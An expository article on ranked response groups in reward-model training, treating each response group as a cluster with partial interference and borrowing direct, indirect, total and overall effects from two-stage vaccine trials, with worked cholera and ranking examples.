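# Rankings of several AI responses as partial interference within response groups

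## Ranked responses, reward models and potential outcomes

Developers train large language models partly on judgements of response quality. A labeller, who may be a person or another model, reads several responses to the same request (the prompt) and ranks them or picks the best. The responses judged together form a response group, and each response's companions are the others in its group. A response's rank depends on its companions as well as its own quality, so an answer that comes first in a weak group may come third in a strong one. Statisticians call it interference when one unit's outcome depends on the treatment another unit received. They developed much of the theory for vaccine trials, in which a villager's risk of infection depends on how many neighbours have had the vaccine. Researchers can use the same tools to study ranked responses, with companions in the place of neighbours.

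### What a reward model does

Training on judgements usually follows a stage in which the model imitates responses that people wrote. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that good demonstrations are expensive and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct example to copy. Choosing the better of two drafts is often much easier than writing an ideal one, so developers collect labellers' choices and fit a reward model to them. This model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward $r$, which should be higher for responses that labellers prefer. It is often a language model with its word-predicting layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

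The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Give each response a worth $w = \exp(r)$. When a labeller compares responses $i$ and $j$, the model sets

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give even odds, and a response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time. Training searches for the rewards under which the recorded choices are most probable. Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula, so their overall level stays undetermined.

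Developers then use the reward model in place of the labellers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Training also penalises large departures from the starting model, because continued training can exploit the reward model's errors. One widely used algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt and rates each response by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average.

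The reward model can also select responses at deployment, with no further training. In best-of-N sampling, as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines it, the language model draws N responses, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the highest-scoring response. A larger N raises the expected reward but requires more computation.

In both uses, the reward model scores one response at a time, with no other responses as input, even if every label in its training data came from a group of responses.

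### Pairs, best-of-K labels and full rankings

Four responses to one prompt, A, B, C and D, can be labelled in several ways. A pairwise label records that A beat B. A best-of-K label (here K is 4) records that A was the best of the group, so A beat each of the other three, but B, C and D remain unordered. A full ranking, such as A, C, B, D, orders all six pairs. In general, a best-of-K label implies K − 1 comparisons and a full ranking implies K(K − 1)/2. With two responses, all of these labels give the same information.

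Researchers often convert group labels into pairs before analysing them, and their results then depend on whether they count pairs or groups. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, expanded 3,144 four-way choices into 9,432 pairs. The chosen response was more agreeable than the other in 16.5% of the pairs, less agreeable in 15.7%, and equally agreeable in the rest. But it was the most agreeable response in only 4.8% of the original groups. A response must exceed all three others to be the most agreeable of four, and each pair compares it with only one of them.

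The Bradley-Terry formula extends naturally to a choice among K responses:

$$P(i \text{ is best of } K) = \frac{w_i}{w_1 + w_2 + \cdots + w_K}.$$

A response wins with probability equal to its share of the group's total worth. The Plackett-Luce model applies this rule again to the remaining responses until every place in the ranking is filled. Suppose A has worth 4, B has worth 2, and C and D have worth 1 each. A wins with probability 2/3 against B alone and 1/2 in the group of four. If two responses as good as A replace C and D, A's chance falls to 4/14, or about 29%. A's reward is log 4 in all three cases, so its chance of winning changes only because the other responses in the group change.

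Best-of-K labelling produces training data, while best-of-N sampling uses a finished reward model to choose a response for a user, though the literature uses similar names for both. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses labelling, in which a model generates N candidates, a person or model identifies the best, and the developer pairs it with either the worst candidate or a random one from the rest. The resulting pairs look ordinary, but each chosen response had to beat N − 1 candidates.

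A developer can also have responses rated individually instead of judged as a group. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a judge model scores each response separately, from 1 to 5, on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. Because the judge doesn't see the other responses in the group, they can't affect the score. They still affect whether a response wins when the scores are compared.

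### How labellers rank groups

The best-known early example of group ranking is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and the reward model's training set covered some 33,000 prompts. To collect comparisons faster, the researchers had labellers rank 4 to 9 responses at a time. They then split each ranking of K responses into all its K(K − 1)/2 pairs, a step called rank breaking, which gives 6 pairs for a group of four and 36 for a group of nine. They trained the reward model on the Bradley-Terry probability of each pair. Because pairs from one ranking are strongly correlated, the researchers kept them together as one training item. They averaged the loss for each prompt over its pairs, so that a group of nine would not count six times as much as a group of four. Each term in the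 resulting loss includes only two of the group's responses.

Groups that large are no longer the norm for human labellers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the survey by Liu and colleagues, describes the most common format as a scale between two responses, running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert also warns that, as of 2026, human preference data is among the most opaque parts of the process, and that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows how they balance human labels against labels from models.

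One large public dataset, Community Alignment, does use bigger groups. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, had 3,603 people in five countries pick the best of four responses, and the dataset contains 233,319 comparisons. The researchers chose the responses in each group carefully, because models tend to give similar answers when sampled independently. On average across the models tested, only 15% of groups of four sampled this way contained a response that expressed traditional values. The figure rose to 60% when the researchers asked a model to write four responses with diverse values in a single output. For the opening turn of each conversation, they combined three of these diverse responses with one default response. A labeller can only reveal a preference for a religious answer to a question about grief if the group contains one,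 so the composition of the group (which kinds of response it holds, and how many of each) limits what can be learned from the labels.

Model judges make it practical to rank larger groups. People tire and struggle to order several items that differ only slightly, whereas a model can rank a whole group in a single query. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had a model that reads images rank three, four or five camera frames by how far a robot arm had progressed with its task. They trained one set of reward models on the full rankings and another on the pairs those rankings implied. In two of the three tasks, one or the other of these methods had the highest mean success rate among the preference-based methods, which is too little evidence to settle whether splitting a ranking into pairs does harm.

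Some recent systems turn a judge's ranking directly into the reward. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that models which compare responses in writing were clearly better at ranking than conventional reward models with the same training data, but lost most of that advantage when they had to supply a score. They therefore had the judge compare sampled responses in pairs and rewarded each response for the number of others it beat. A judge's comparisons can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Wang and colleagues query the judge repeatedly, take majority votes, and resolve any remaining cycle by looking for the order that overrides the fewest votes. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) lists cycles, ties and inconsistent rankings among the difficulties of ranking more than two responses.

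*RankBuffer* (2026) applies a similar idea to groups of eight. The judge first places each response in a ranked list of earlier responses to the same prompt, then ranks those that land in the same position against one another. The final order determines the rewards, which are evenly spaced from −1 for the worst response to +1 for the best, so the best of eight poor responses earns the same reward as the best of eight excellent ones. Across four benchmarks, the trained model averaged 3.83 points more than the strongest rival trained on separately assigned scores, but the same judge model supplied the training signal and graded the benchmarks.

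### Potential outcomes, consistency and interference

Causal inference compares what happens under one choice with what would have happened under another. Suppose Ben is deciding whether to set an alarm for seven. Setting the alarm is the treatment, and whether he is awake at seven is the outcome. Ben has two potential outcomes, $Y(1)$ if he sets the alarm and $Y(0)$ if he does not, and the effect of the alarm on Ben is the difference between them. Researchers can observe only one of the two on any given morning, so they usually estimate average effects over many people, which requires assumptions.

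Consistency is the assumption that the observed outcome is the potential outcome for the treatment received. If Ben set the alarm, what happened that morning was $Y(1)$. The assumption fails if "set an alarm" covers both a phone buzzing under a pillow and a bell beside the bed, because $Y(1)$ then has no single meaning.

Under the no-interference assumption, Ben's outcome depends only on his own treatment. The assumption fails if he shares a flat with Ana, whose alarm is loud enough to wake them both. Whether Ben wakes without an alarm of his own then depends on whether Ana set hers, so he has four potential outcomes instead of two, one for each combination of the two alarms. His own alarm may have a large effect when Ana's is silent, but it has none when hers has already woken him.

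### Preference labels as causal outcomes

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) applies this framework to reward modelling. The unit is a labeller, and the treatment consists of the prompt $x$ and both responses, $y$ and $y'$, that the labeller reads. The outcome is the label $L$, which is 1 if the labeller prefers $y$ and 0 otherwise. Each labeller has a potential label $L(x; y, y')$ for every prompt and pair of responses they might have seen. A developer wants to know the average potential label, including for texts that no labeller has read.

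Three assumptions connect this average to data. Consistency means that the recorded label is the potential label for the texts that the person actually saw. Unconfoundedness means that the texts a person receives are unrelated to how that person would judge them. Positivity means that every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of turning up. Together they give

$$E[L(x; y, y')] = E[L(x; y, y') \mid x, y, y' \text{ shown}] = E[L \mid x, y, y' \text{ shown}].$$

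The first step holds because, under unconfoundedness, the people who saw these texts would on average judge them as everyone else would, and positivity ensures that some people did see them. The second step follows from consistency. A researcher can compute the average on the right from recorded labels.

Ordinary data collection can violate these assumptions. When users write their own prompts, the prompts may be correlated with the users' preferences. Doctors, for example, may ask specialised questions and also like technical answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated an extreme version with two kinds of labeller, one concerned with helpfulness and the other with harmlessness, and trained three reward models. When each kind of labeller saw only its own kind of prompt, the accuracy of all three models on the other kind of prompt fell to just below 55%, little better than chance.

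Positivity cannot strictly hold for text, because nearly all possible responses will never appear in any dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with the weaker requirement that a limited set of features determines the rewards and that every combination of those features occurs. Even near-violations of this requirement reduce accuracy. They trained reward models on data in which truthfulness and instruction following were correlated, then tested them on data where the correlation was negative. As the training correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on that test fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. On data like the training set, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so a developer who tested only on such data would have noticed very little.

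Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list no separate assumption of no interference, and for the label they hardly need one. The treatment includes both responses, so $L(x; y, y')$ already includes the companion response's influence on the label. The notation does assume that one person's label does not depend on what other labellers read. They make a stronger assumption when they connect labels to the Bradley-Terry model. They give each response a potential reward $R(x, y)$, which depends on the prompt and the response but not on the companion, and write the expected label as $\sigma(R(x, y) - R'(x, y'))$. They do allow $R$ and $R'$ to follow different distributions, for instance because people favour whichever response is on the left. This accounts for the companion's position on the screen but not its content.

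Their framework covers only two responses. Extending it to K is simple in theory, because the whole group becomes the treatment and the same two-step proof still works. But positivity becomes much harder to satisfy. A hundred candidate responses to one prompt form 4,950 pairs but about 3.9 million groups of four, and a labelling project will cover almost none of those groups. A developer who wants to know what one response contributed to a group's label also needs to treat the single response as the unit and the other responses in the group as the source of interference.

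## Partial interference and its effects in vaccine trials

Vaccine researchers have long had to separate a vaccine's effect on the person who receives it from its effect on people nearby. A vaccinated person may protect others by never catching the disease, and so never passing it on, or by being less infectious after catching it. *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (VanderWeele, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Halloran, 2014) gives an example of reduced infectiousness from Niakhar, Senegal, where people who caught whooping cough despite vaccination were an estimated 67% less infectious to their households than unvaccinated patients.

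They also describe the United Kingdom's campaign against group C meningococcal disease, which began in November 1999 and reached about 75% of children and adolescents. Among those who stayed unvaccinated, the rate fell by two-thirds, from 4.08 cases per 100,000 in 1998–99 to 1.36 in 2001–02. Comparing two periods can't rule out other causes, but such a large fall among unvaccinated people is hard to reconcile with the no-interference assumption.

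### Partial interference

Without that assumption, each person could have a different potential outcome under every possible combination of treatments in the study. With 20 people who may or may not receive a vaccine, there are 2<sup>20</sup> combinations, about a million.

Partial interference is the assumption that people affect others in their own group but nobody outside it. Let $\mathbf{z}$ list the treatments of everyone in the study and $\mathbf{z}_i$ those of group $i$ alone. For person $j$ in group $i$, the assumption is

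$$Y_{ij}(\mathbf{z}) = Y_{ij}(\mathbf{z}_i).$$

If the 20 people live in four separate villages of five, each person has 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 potential outcomes. Many researchers also assume stratified interference, under which a person's outcome depends on their own treatment and on how many other group members are treated, not which ones. Each villager then has ten potential outcomes, one for each combination of their own treatment (vaccinated or not) and the number of vaccinated neighbours (zero to four). A rule that summarises the other members' treatments in this way is called an exposure mapping.

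The name "partial interference" comes from Sobel's 2006 analysis of Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that offered some families in poor neighbourhoods of five American cities vouchers to help them move. Families at the same site often knew each other, so one family's move could make life worse for those who stayed. Sobel assumed that families at one site did not affect families at another. He showed that the usual comparison of families with and without vouchers gives the vouchers' effect on recipients minus the effect of losing neighbours on everyone else. Suppose moving lowers a family's well-being score by 2 points and losing neighbours lowers it by 5. Voucher families then score 3 points higher than the rest, so the programme looks beneficial even though it harmed both groups.

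Whether groups are separate depends on the setting. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (Basse and Feller, 2017) treats households as the groups in a study of school attendance, but acknowledges that friends from different households may skip school together. Groups of ranked responses may likewise not be separate when one labeller judges many of them.

### Two-stage randomisation and the four effects

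A trial in which every village has the same vaccine coverage can't show what would happen at another level. In 2008, Hudgens and Halloran proposed a design that varies coverage as well as individual treatment. Investigators first assign each group at random to a coverage level, such as 50% or 30%, then choose at random which of its members receive the vaccine and which a placebo. Researchers have since used similar designs outside vaccination. In a Honduran trial of health education, *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, investigators randomised villages to a dosage and then households within them.

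Let $\bar{Y}(1;c)$ be the average risk of disease for vaccinated people in groups with coverage $c$, and $\bar{Y}(0;c)$ the average risk for people on placebo. Let $\bar{Y}(c)$ be the average for everyone in those groups. With a high coverage $h$ and a low coverage $l$, Hudgens and Halloran's four effects are as follows, written so that a positive number means cases prevented:

| Effect | Formula | Comparison |
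|---|---|---|
| Direct, at coverage $c$ | $D(c) = \bar{Y}(0;c) - \bar{Y}(1;c)$ | Placebo against vaccine at the same coverage |
| Indirect | $I = \bar{Y}(0;l) - \bar{Y}(0;h)$ | Placebo at low coverage against placebo at high coverage |
| Total | $T = \bar{Y}(0;l) - \bar{Y}(1;h)$ | Placebo at low coverage against vaccine at high coverage |
| Overall | $O = \bar{Y}(l) - \bar{Y}(h)$ | Everyone at low coverage against everyone at high coverage |

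Adding and subtracting $\bar{Y}(0;h)$ in the formula for the total effect shows that $T = I + D(h)$. The overall effect has a less obvious decomposition, which VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen published in 2011. Since a share $c$ of each group has the vaccine, the group's average risk is $\bar{Y}(c) = \bar{Y}(0;c) - c\,D(c)$. Substituting this for both coverage levels gives

$$O = I + h\,D(h) - l\,D(l).$$

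Without interference, the indirect effect is zero, the total effect equals the direct effect, and the direct effect is the same at every coverage level.

### A hypothetical cholera trial

Hudgens and Halloran illustrated the effects with an imaginary two-stage trial, using figures based on a real cholera vaccine study. Two areas have 50% vaccine coverage and three have 30%. The table gives the cases in each area, as VanderWeele and colleagues reproduce them, and the resulting rates per 1,000 people per year.

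| Area | Coverage | Vaccine: cases / people | Rate | Placebo: cases / people | Rate | Everyone: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 16 / 12,541 | 1.28 | 18 / 12,541 | 1.44 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 50% | 26 / 11,513 | 2.26 | 54 / 11,513 | 4.69 | 3.47 |
| 3 | 30% | 17 / 10,772 | 1.58 | 119 / 25,134 | 4.73 | 3.79 |
| 4 | 30% | 22 / 8,883 | 2.48 | 122 / 20,727 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| 5 | 30% | 15 / 5,627 | 2.67 | 92 / 13,130 | 7.01 | 5.70 |
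| Mean of areas | 50% | | 1.767 | | 3.063 | 2.415 |
| Mean of areas | 30% | | 2.240 | | 5.876 | 4.785 |

Each effect is one subtraction between the means in the last two rows:

- Direct effect at 50% coverage: 3.063 − 1.767 = 1.296
- Direct effect at 30% coverage: 5.876 − 2.240 = 3.636
- Indirect effect: 5.876 − 3.063 = 2.813
- Total effect: 5.876 − 1.767 = 4.109
- Overall effect: 4.785 − 2.415 = 2.370

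These agree with the published values of 1.30, 3.64, 2.81, 4.11 and 2.37. The vaccine's direct effect is nearly three times as large at 30% coverage as at 50%, so the vaccine's effect has no single value here. A placebo recipient's risk at 50% coverage is about half that at 30%, which leaves fewer cases for a person's own vaccination to prevent.

The overall effect is smaller than the indirect effect, even though it also counts the people who gained a vaccine, because direct protection prevents fewer cases across the whole area at the higher coverage. It prevents 0.5 × 1.296 = 0.648 cases per 1,000 people at 50% coverage and 0.3 × 3.636 = 1.091 at 30%. More people have the vaccine at 50%, but each gains much less from it. The decomposition gives 2.813 + 0.648 − 1.091 = 2.370, as before.

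Five areas are too few for precise estimates. The two areas with 50% coverage have placebo rates of 1.44 and 4.69, and the indirect effect of 2.81 has an estimated variance of 3.079, or a standard error of about 1.75. The results also depend on how the analyst weights the areas. The means above count every area equally, so they describe the average area. Pooling all the people at each coverage level gives large areas more weight and describes the average person, which lowers the indirect effect from 2.81 to 2.65. Basse and Feller recommend reporting both versions because their precision typically differs.

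### When the number vaccinated is fixed

The direct effect is meant to isolate the effect of a person's own vaccination. In 2011 VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen objected that it does not when investigators fix the number vaccinated in each group, as in Hudgens and Halloran's design. Eck, Morozova and Crawford (2018) restate the objection in *Randomization for the susceptibility effect of an infectious disease intervention*. If exactly $m$ members of a group receive the vaccine, a vaccinated member has $m-1$ vaccinated neighbours and an unvaccinated member has $m$, so the two differ in their neighbours' vaccination as well as their own.

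A vaccine that doesn't protect its recipients but stops them infecting others can appear to harm them. Suppose exactly two people in a household of four receive this vaccine, and each unvaccinated housemate adds 10 percentage points to a person's risk. A vaccinated member lives with two unvaccinated people and has a 20% risk, while an unvaccinated member lives with only one and has a 10% risk. The direct effect, calculated as the unvaccinated risk minus the vaccinated risk, is 10 − 20 = −10 points, although nobody's own vaccination changes their own risk.

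In symbols, with $\mathbf{Z}_{-j}$ for the treatments of everyone in the group except $j$, the direct effect for person $j$ is

$$E[Y_j(0,\mathbf{Z}_{-j}) \mid Z_j = 0] - E[Y_j(1,\mathbf{Z}_{-j}) \mid Z_j = 1].$$

The two terms average over different neighbours because they condition on different values of $Z_j$. In *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017) therefore call this quantity the average distributional shift effect and point out that it can differ from zero even when every individual effect is zero.

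VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen's remedy is to average both terms over the same neighbours. Their version of the direct effect conditions both on the same value of $Z_j$:

$$E[Y_j(0,\mathbf{Z}_{-j}) - Y_j(1,\mathbf{Z}_{-j}) \mid Z_j = z].$$

In the household example this is zero, as it should be. They also considered Bernoulli randomisation, in which investigators in effect toss a separate coin for each person. Each person's treatment is then independent of everyone else's, so vaccinated and unvaccinated people have the same mix of neighbours on average and the original formula gives the right answer. However, coverage varies by chance. With a fair coin, a household of four has a one in eight chance of ending up with everyone or no one vaccinated.

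If investigators fix the number of vaccinated people per household, a new definition alone doesn't supply the missing data. When exactly two of four household members are vaccinated, no unvaccinated person has only one vaccinated housemate. Households with exactly one vaccinated member do contain such people, so under stratified interference, a trial with both kinds of household can make the comparison. Basse and Feller's attendance study has this structure. The School District of Philadelphia sent parents letters about the absences of one randomly chosen student in each of about two-thirds of 3,876 households with several eligible students. The researchers compared these students with students in households that received no letters. Neither group had siblings who were the subject of letters, so only the student's own treatment differed. The chosen students' siblings also attended more, with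 an increase roughly 60 to 80% as large as that of the chosen students.

The objection matters more in small groups than in large ones. In the cholera example, a vaccinated person in area 1 has 12,540 vaccinated neighbours and a placebo recipient has 12,541, which should make almost no difference. In a group of four responses, one of the other three responses changes.

For infectious diseases, the error can reverse the sign of an estimate. Eck and colleagues model the rate at which a still-healthy person $j$ becomes infected at time $t$. Leaving out differences between individuals, it is

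$$\lambda_j(t) = e^{\beta x_j}\Big(a + \sum_{k \neq j} y_k(t)\, e^{\gamma x_k}\Big).$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 if person $j$ has the vaccine, $a$ is the risk from outside the group, and $y_k(t)$ is 1 if neighbour $k$ is infected. A negative $\beta$ means the vaccine protects its recipient, and a negative $\gamma$ means it makes an infected recipient less contagious. Even when both are negative, the direct effect can provably indicate harm if the number vaccinated is fixed. According to *Causal identification of infectious disease intervention effects in a clustered population* (2021), such reversals arise when the vaccine reduces infectiousness much more than susceptibility.

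*Causal Identification under Interference* (Owusu and Avila Márquez, 2026) extends the point well beyond vaccines. It shows that for four standard research designs, an analysis that ignores interference gives an average direct effect plus a bias. Each term in the bias multiplies the strength of some interference by a difference in how other units' treatments are distributed between the two groups compared, so the bias is zero when there is no such difference, however strong the interference. In simulations based on an Italian study of temporary workers, the true direct effect was 0.18. The bias was zero when people took up agency work independently and 0.158 when a strong regional shock moved many of their decisions together.

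### Trials without the second stage

Many vaccine trials randomise only whole clusters, such as neighbourhoods, and offer everyone eligible in a cluster the same vaccine. If everyone accepts, investigators can estimate the overall effect, which then equals the total effect, but they cannot measure an indirect effect because no one eligible in a vaccine cluster is left unvaccinated. Usually some people decline. *Estimands and Inference in Cluster-Randomized Vaccine Trials* (Kilpatrick, Hudgens and Halloran, 2019) works out what a trial can estimate in that case, provided it also records the health of those who decline.

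Kilpatrick and colleagues use the example of a typhoid vaccine trial in Kolkata, which offered the typhoid vaccine to 40 clusters and a hepatitis A vaccine to 40 others as a control. About 60% of residents took part, without knowing which vaccine their cluster had. The original records are not public, so Kilpatrick and colleagues simulated data to match the trial's published totals. Over two years, the typhoid vaccine prevented an estimated 2.49 cases per 1,000 residents (the overall effect), 3.30 per 1,000 participants (the total effect) and 1.29 per 1,000 non-participants (the indirect effect). Each estimate compares the same kind of people across randomised clusters, but the total effect describes only people who chose to take part, and the indirect effect only those who chose not to. In a two-stage trial, both effects describe the same population.

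The direct effect cannot be estimated without further assumptions, because participants and non-participants were not comparable. In the control clusters, where nobody received the typhoid vaccine, participants had 2.57 more cases per 1,000 than non-participants. People at higher risk may have been keener to join, or participants may have been quicker to see a doctor. Within the vaccine clusters, vaccinated people had 0.56 more cases per 1,000 than unvaccinated people, but this difference does not show that the vaccine was useless or harmful.

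Kilpatrick and colleagues suggest using the gap in the control clusters to estimate this confounding. Subtracting one gap from the other gives 2.57 − 0.56 = 2.01 cases prevented per 1,000. This equals the total effect minus the indirect effect (3.30 − 1.29), because both calculations use the same four averages. It is the direct effect only if participants, without the typhoid vaccine, would have gained as much from their neighbours' vaccination as non-participants did. Participants had a higher initial risk, so they might have gained more, which would make the direct effect smaller than 2.01. The trial can't test this, because every participant in a vaccine cluster received the vaccine. Randomising the participants in a second stage would have left some of them without it.

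## The response group as an interference cluster

In a vaccine trial, the unit is a person and the cluster is a household or village. With ranked responses, a researcher has to choose whether the unit is the labelling task, in which one labeller judges one response group, or a single response in that group. Whether the responses in a group interfere with one another depends on this choice.

### The task or the response as the unit

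If the unit is the task, as it is for Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, the prompt and all K responses form the treatment, and the outcome is the full ranking or the best-of-K label. The responses can't interfere with one another because they are parts of a single treatment, like the ingredients of a pill.

*Causal Inference with Ranking Data* (Atsusaka, 2022) develops potential outcomes for whole rankings. In one application, Californians ranked seven parties, including the victim, the officers and the governor, by their responsibility for a fatal police shooting in Sacramento. Some first read about earlier police violence in the city, and others about police reforms. Each respondent has one potential ranking for each version of the text. Atsusaka summarises the difference between versions as the change in a party's average rank or in the probability that one party ranks above another. The study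 varied the background information and kept the seven items the same, whereas in a response group the items themselves vary.

Atsusaka's work prompted an argument on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, under the title *Causal Inference with Ranking Data?*. A reader suspected that ranks badly violate the no-interference assumption, and a commenter agreed that moving one item up must push another down. Someone else replied that each person has only one outcome, a complete ranking, and that people don't influence each other's rankings. Both sides were right, because the first two were treating each item as a unit and the third was treating each person as one.

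If the unit is a single response, its outcome is its place in the ranking, or whether it won, and depends on both its own text and the other responses in its group. Political scientists already write outcomes this way in conjoint experiments, where respondents choose between profiles (of election candidates, for example) whose attributes the researcher has randomised. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) writes a profile's outcome as a function of that profile and the unordered set of its competitors. This assumes that profiles in one task do not affect choices in another (no carryover) and that the order of profiles within a task does not affect the outcome.

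The no-carryover assumption is partial interference under another name. Let $\mathbf{g}$ list the contents of every response group in a dataset and $\mathbf{g}_i$ those of group $i$ alone. With the task as the unit, no interference means that the ranking $\mathbf{R}_i$ depends only on its own group:

$$\mathbf{R}_i(\mathbf{g}) = \mathbf{R}_i(\mathbf{g}_i).$$

But $\mathbf{R}_i$ is just the list of places $(Y_{i1}, \ldots, Y_{iK})$, and a list depends only on $\mathbf{g}_i$ exactly when every entry does. The equation is therefore equivalent to

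$$Y_{ij}(\mathbf{g}) = Y_{ij}(\mathbf{g}_i) \quad \text{for every response } j,$$

which is partial interference with the response as the unit. The same events break both versions. If the best response in one group exposes a trick in the question, the labeller may start looking for tricks in the next group and rank it differently.

Partial interference allows any kind of influence inside a group. In the most general notation, a labeller's evaluation of response $y_j$ to prompt $x$ is $R(x, y_j; \mathbf{y}_{-j})$, where $\mathbf{y}_{-j}$ lists the companions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar write $R(x, y)$ instead. Leaving the companions out of the brackets amounts to assuming no interference within the group:

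$$R(x, y_j; \mathbf{y}_{-j}) = R(x, y_j) \quad \text{for all companions } \mathbf{y}_{-j}.$$

Anyone who trains an ordinary reward model also assumes that a labeller's evaluation of a response doesn't depend on the other responses in the group, since the model's only inputs are the prompt and one response. Even if this is true, the response's rank still depends on the others.

### Four sources of dependence

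Labels within a group can depend on one another for four reasons. Two are forms of interference: competition for places in the ranking and context effects. The other two, differences between labellers and shared errors, can cause labels to be correlated even when no response affects how the labeller judges another.

Responses in a ranked group compete for places. Suppose a labeller would score four responses 9, 7, 5 and 4 out of ten. If a response that deserves a 10 replaces the one that scored 5, the response with a 9 drops from first place to second, though its score is unchanged. With four equally good responses, the correlation between any two responses' wins is −1/3. *Prominence Perceptions as a Heuristic in Contexts of Low Information* (2023) notes the same constraint in conjoint experiments, where choosing one profile means rejecting the others, so the outcomes in a task are strongly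 negatively correlated. Online shops face a similar problem when they test discounts. Changing the price of some items in a ranked list can alter sales of the others, so randomising prices item by item can badly bias the experiment (*Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking*, 2025).

A context effect changes the evaluation itself. A 200-word answer might earn an 8 beside three rambling answers and a 6 beside three that answer the question in one sentence. The equation for $R(x, y_j)$ then fails because the answer has no single reward. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives a reason to expect such effects. It argues that some labels reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak preferences that people construct during the task, and some reflect no preference at all. A labeller who forms an opinion while reading the group can easily use the other answers as a standard.

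Labellers may also differ in taste. Suppose a group has two concise responses, A and B, and a detailed one, C. Half the labellers prefer both concise responses to C, and the other half prefer C to both. A and B each beat C half the time, but they always do so together because the same labeller judges both. This correlation arises even though no labeller's opinion of B depends on A. Liu and colleagues put differences in taste first in their list of statistical problems in RLHF because these differences enter when the data are produced and so affect every later step.

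An error can create the same pattern even when all labellers have the same tastes. Suppose A and B give the correct date of a battle and C and D give a wrong one. A labeller who misremembers the date will mark down both A and B. If another text replaced B, the labeller would still mark down A, so the two low scores are correlated without any interference between the responses. An error that lowers all four scores equally, such as one caused by a labeller's bad mood, doesn't affect the ranking.

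Fu, Samii and Wang (2026), in *Inference for Group Interaction Experiments*, draw a related distinction between two reasons why outcomes may be correlated within a group of people. Similar people may have already gathered there, or the members may have influenced one another. Random assignment to groups removes the correlation due to prior similarity but not the correlation due to influence. With AI responses, it would also leave any correlation caused by a labeller's errors, because the same labeller still judges every response in a group, so correlated scores in randomly formed groups do not prove interference.

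### One improved response or three

The effects from vaccine trials are easiest to see in a small example. Suppose a developer has four plain drafts for each prompt, each with a worth of 1. An editor can correct a draft's facts, which raises its worth to 3. The developer runs a two-stage experiment, first choosing at random whether the editor will improve one draft or three in a given group, then choosing at random which drafts. Each response wins with probability equal to its share of the group's total worth, so its chance depends on how many of its three companions are improved:

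| Improved companions | Improved response wins | Plain response wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 1/6 | 5/24 |
| 2 | 3/10 | 1/8 | 7/40 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/10 | 3/20 |

In a group with one improved response, that response has no improved companions and wins with probability 1/2. Each plain response has one improved companion and wins with probability 1/6. In a group with three improved responses, each of them has two improved companions and wins with probability 3/10. The one plain response has three improved companions and wins with probability 1/10.

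Each effect is a difference in wins, either improved minus plain or the high number of improvements minus the low number. A positive effect therefore means more wins, which is the good outcome. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) subtracts in the same order.

| Effect | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, one improved | 1/2 − 1/6 | 1/3 |
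| Direct, three improved | 3/10 − 1/10 | 1/5 |
| Indirect | 1/10 − 1/6 | −1/15 |
| Total | 3/10 − 1/6 | 2/15 |
| Overall | 1/4 − 1/4 | 0 |

The total effect is again the indirect effect plus the direct effect at the higher level, since −1/15 + 1/5 = 2/15. The direct effect is smaller when more responses are improved, just as it was smaller at higher vaccine coverage in the cholera example. But the indirect effect is harmful here, whereas people on placebo benefited from their neighbours' vaccination. A plain response loses about 7 percentage points when the editor improves two more of its companions.

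In both kinds of group, the edit triples a draft's worth, which adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the reward. But a developer who measured the edit by wins would find an effect of 33 percentage points in one kind of group and 20 in the other.

### Why the overall effect is always zero

The overall effect is zero in this example and would be zero for any other worths. Each group of K responses has exactly one winner, so the average response wins with probability 1/K. In a full ranking, the places 1 to K each occur once, so the average place is (K + 1)/2. Neither average depends on what the responses contain or how the labeller chooses, so context effects and careless labelling don't change them. The result holds only if K stays fixed, since 1/K differs between groups of four and groups of nine.

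Sävje and colleagues describe another natural measure, the difference between treating everyone and treating no one. For a vaccine, this is the benefit of vaccinating everyone. For ranked groups it is also zero, because each of four improved responses wins a quarter of the time, just as each of four plain ones does. If every group contained only improved responses or only plain ones, the labels would hold no information about the edit, however many the developer collected.

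The zero also ties the remaining effects together. In this example $l$ is 1/4 and $h$ is 3/4, the shares of responses that the editor improves. The decomposition of the overall effect, which VanderWeele and colleagues give for vaccines, becomes

$$0 = I + h\,D(h) - l\,D(l) = -\frac{1}{15} + \frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{5} - \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{3}.$$

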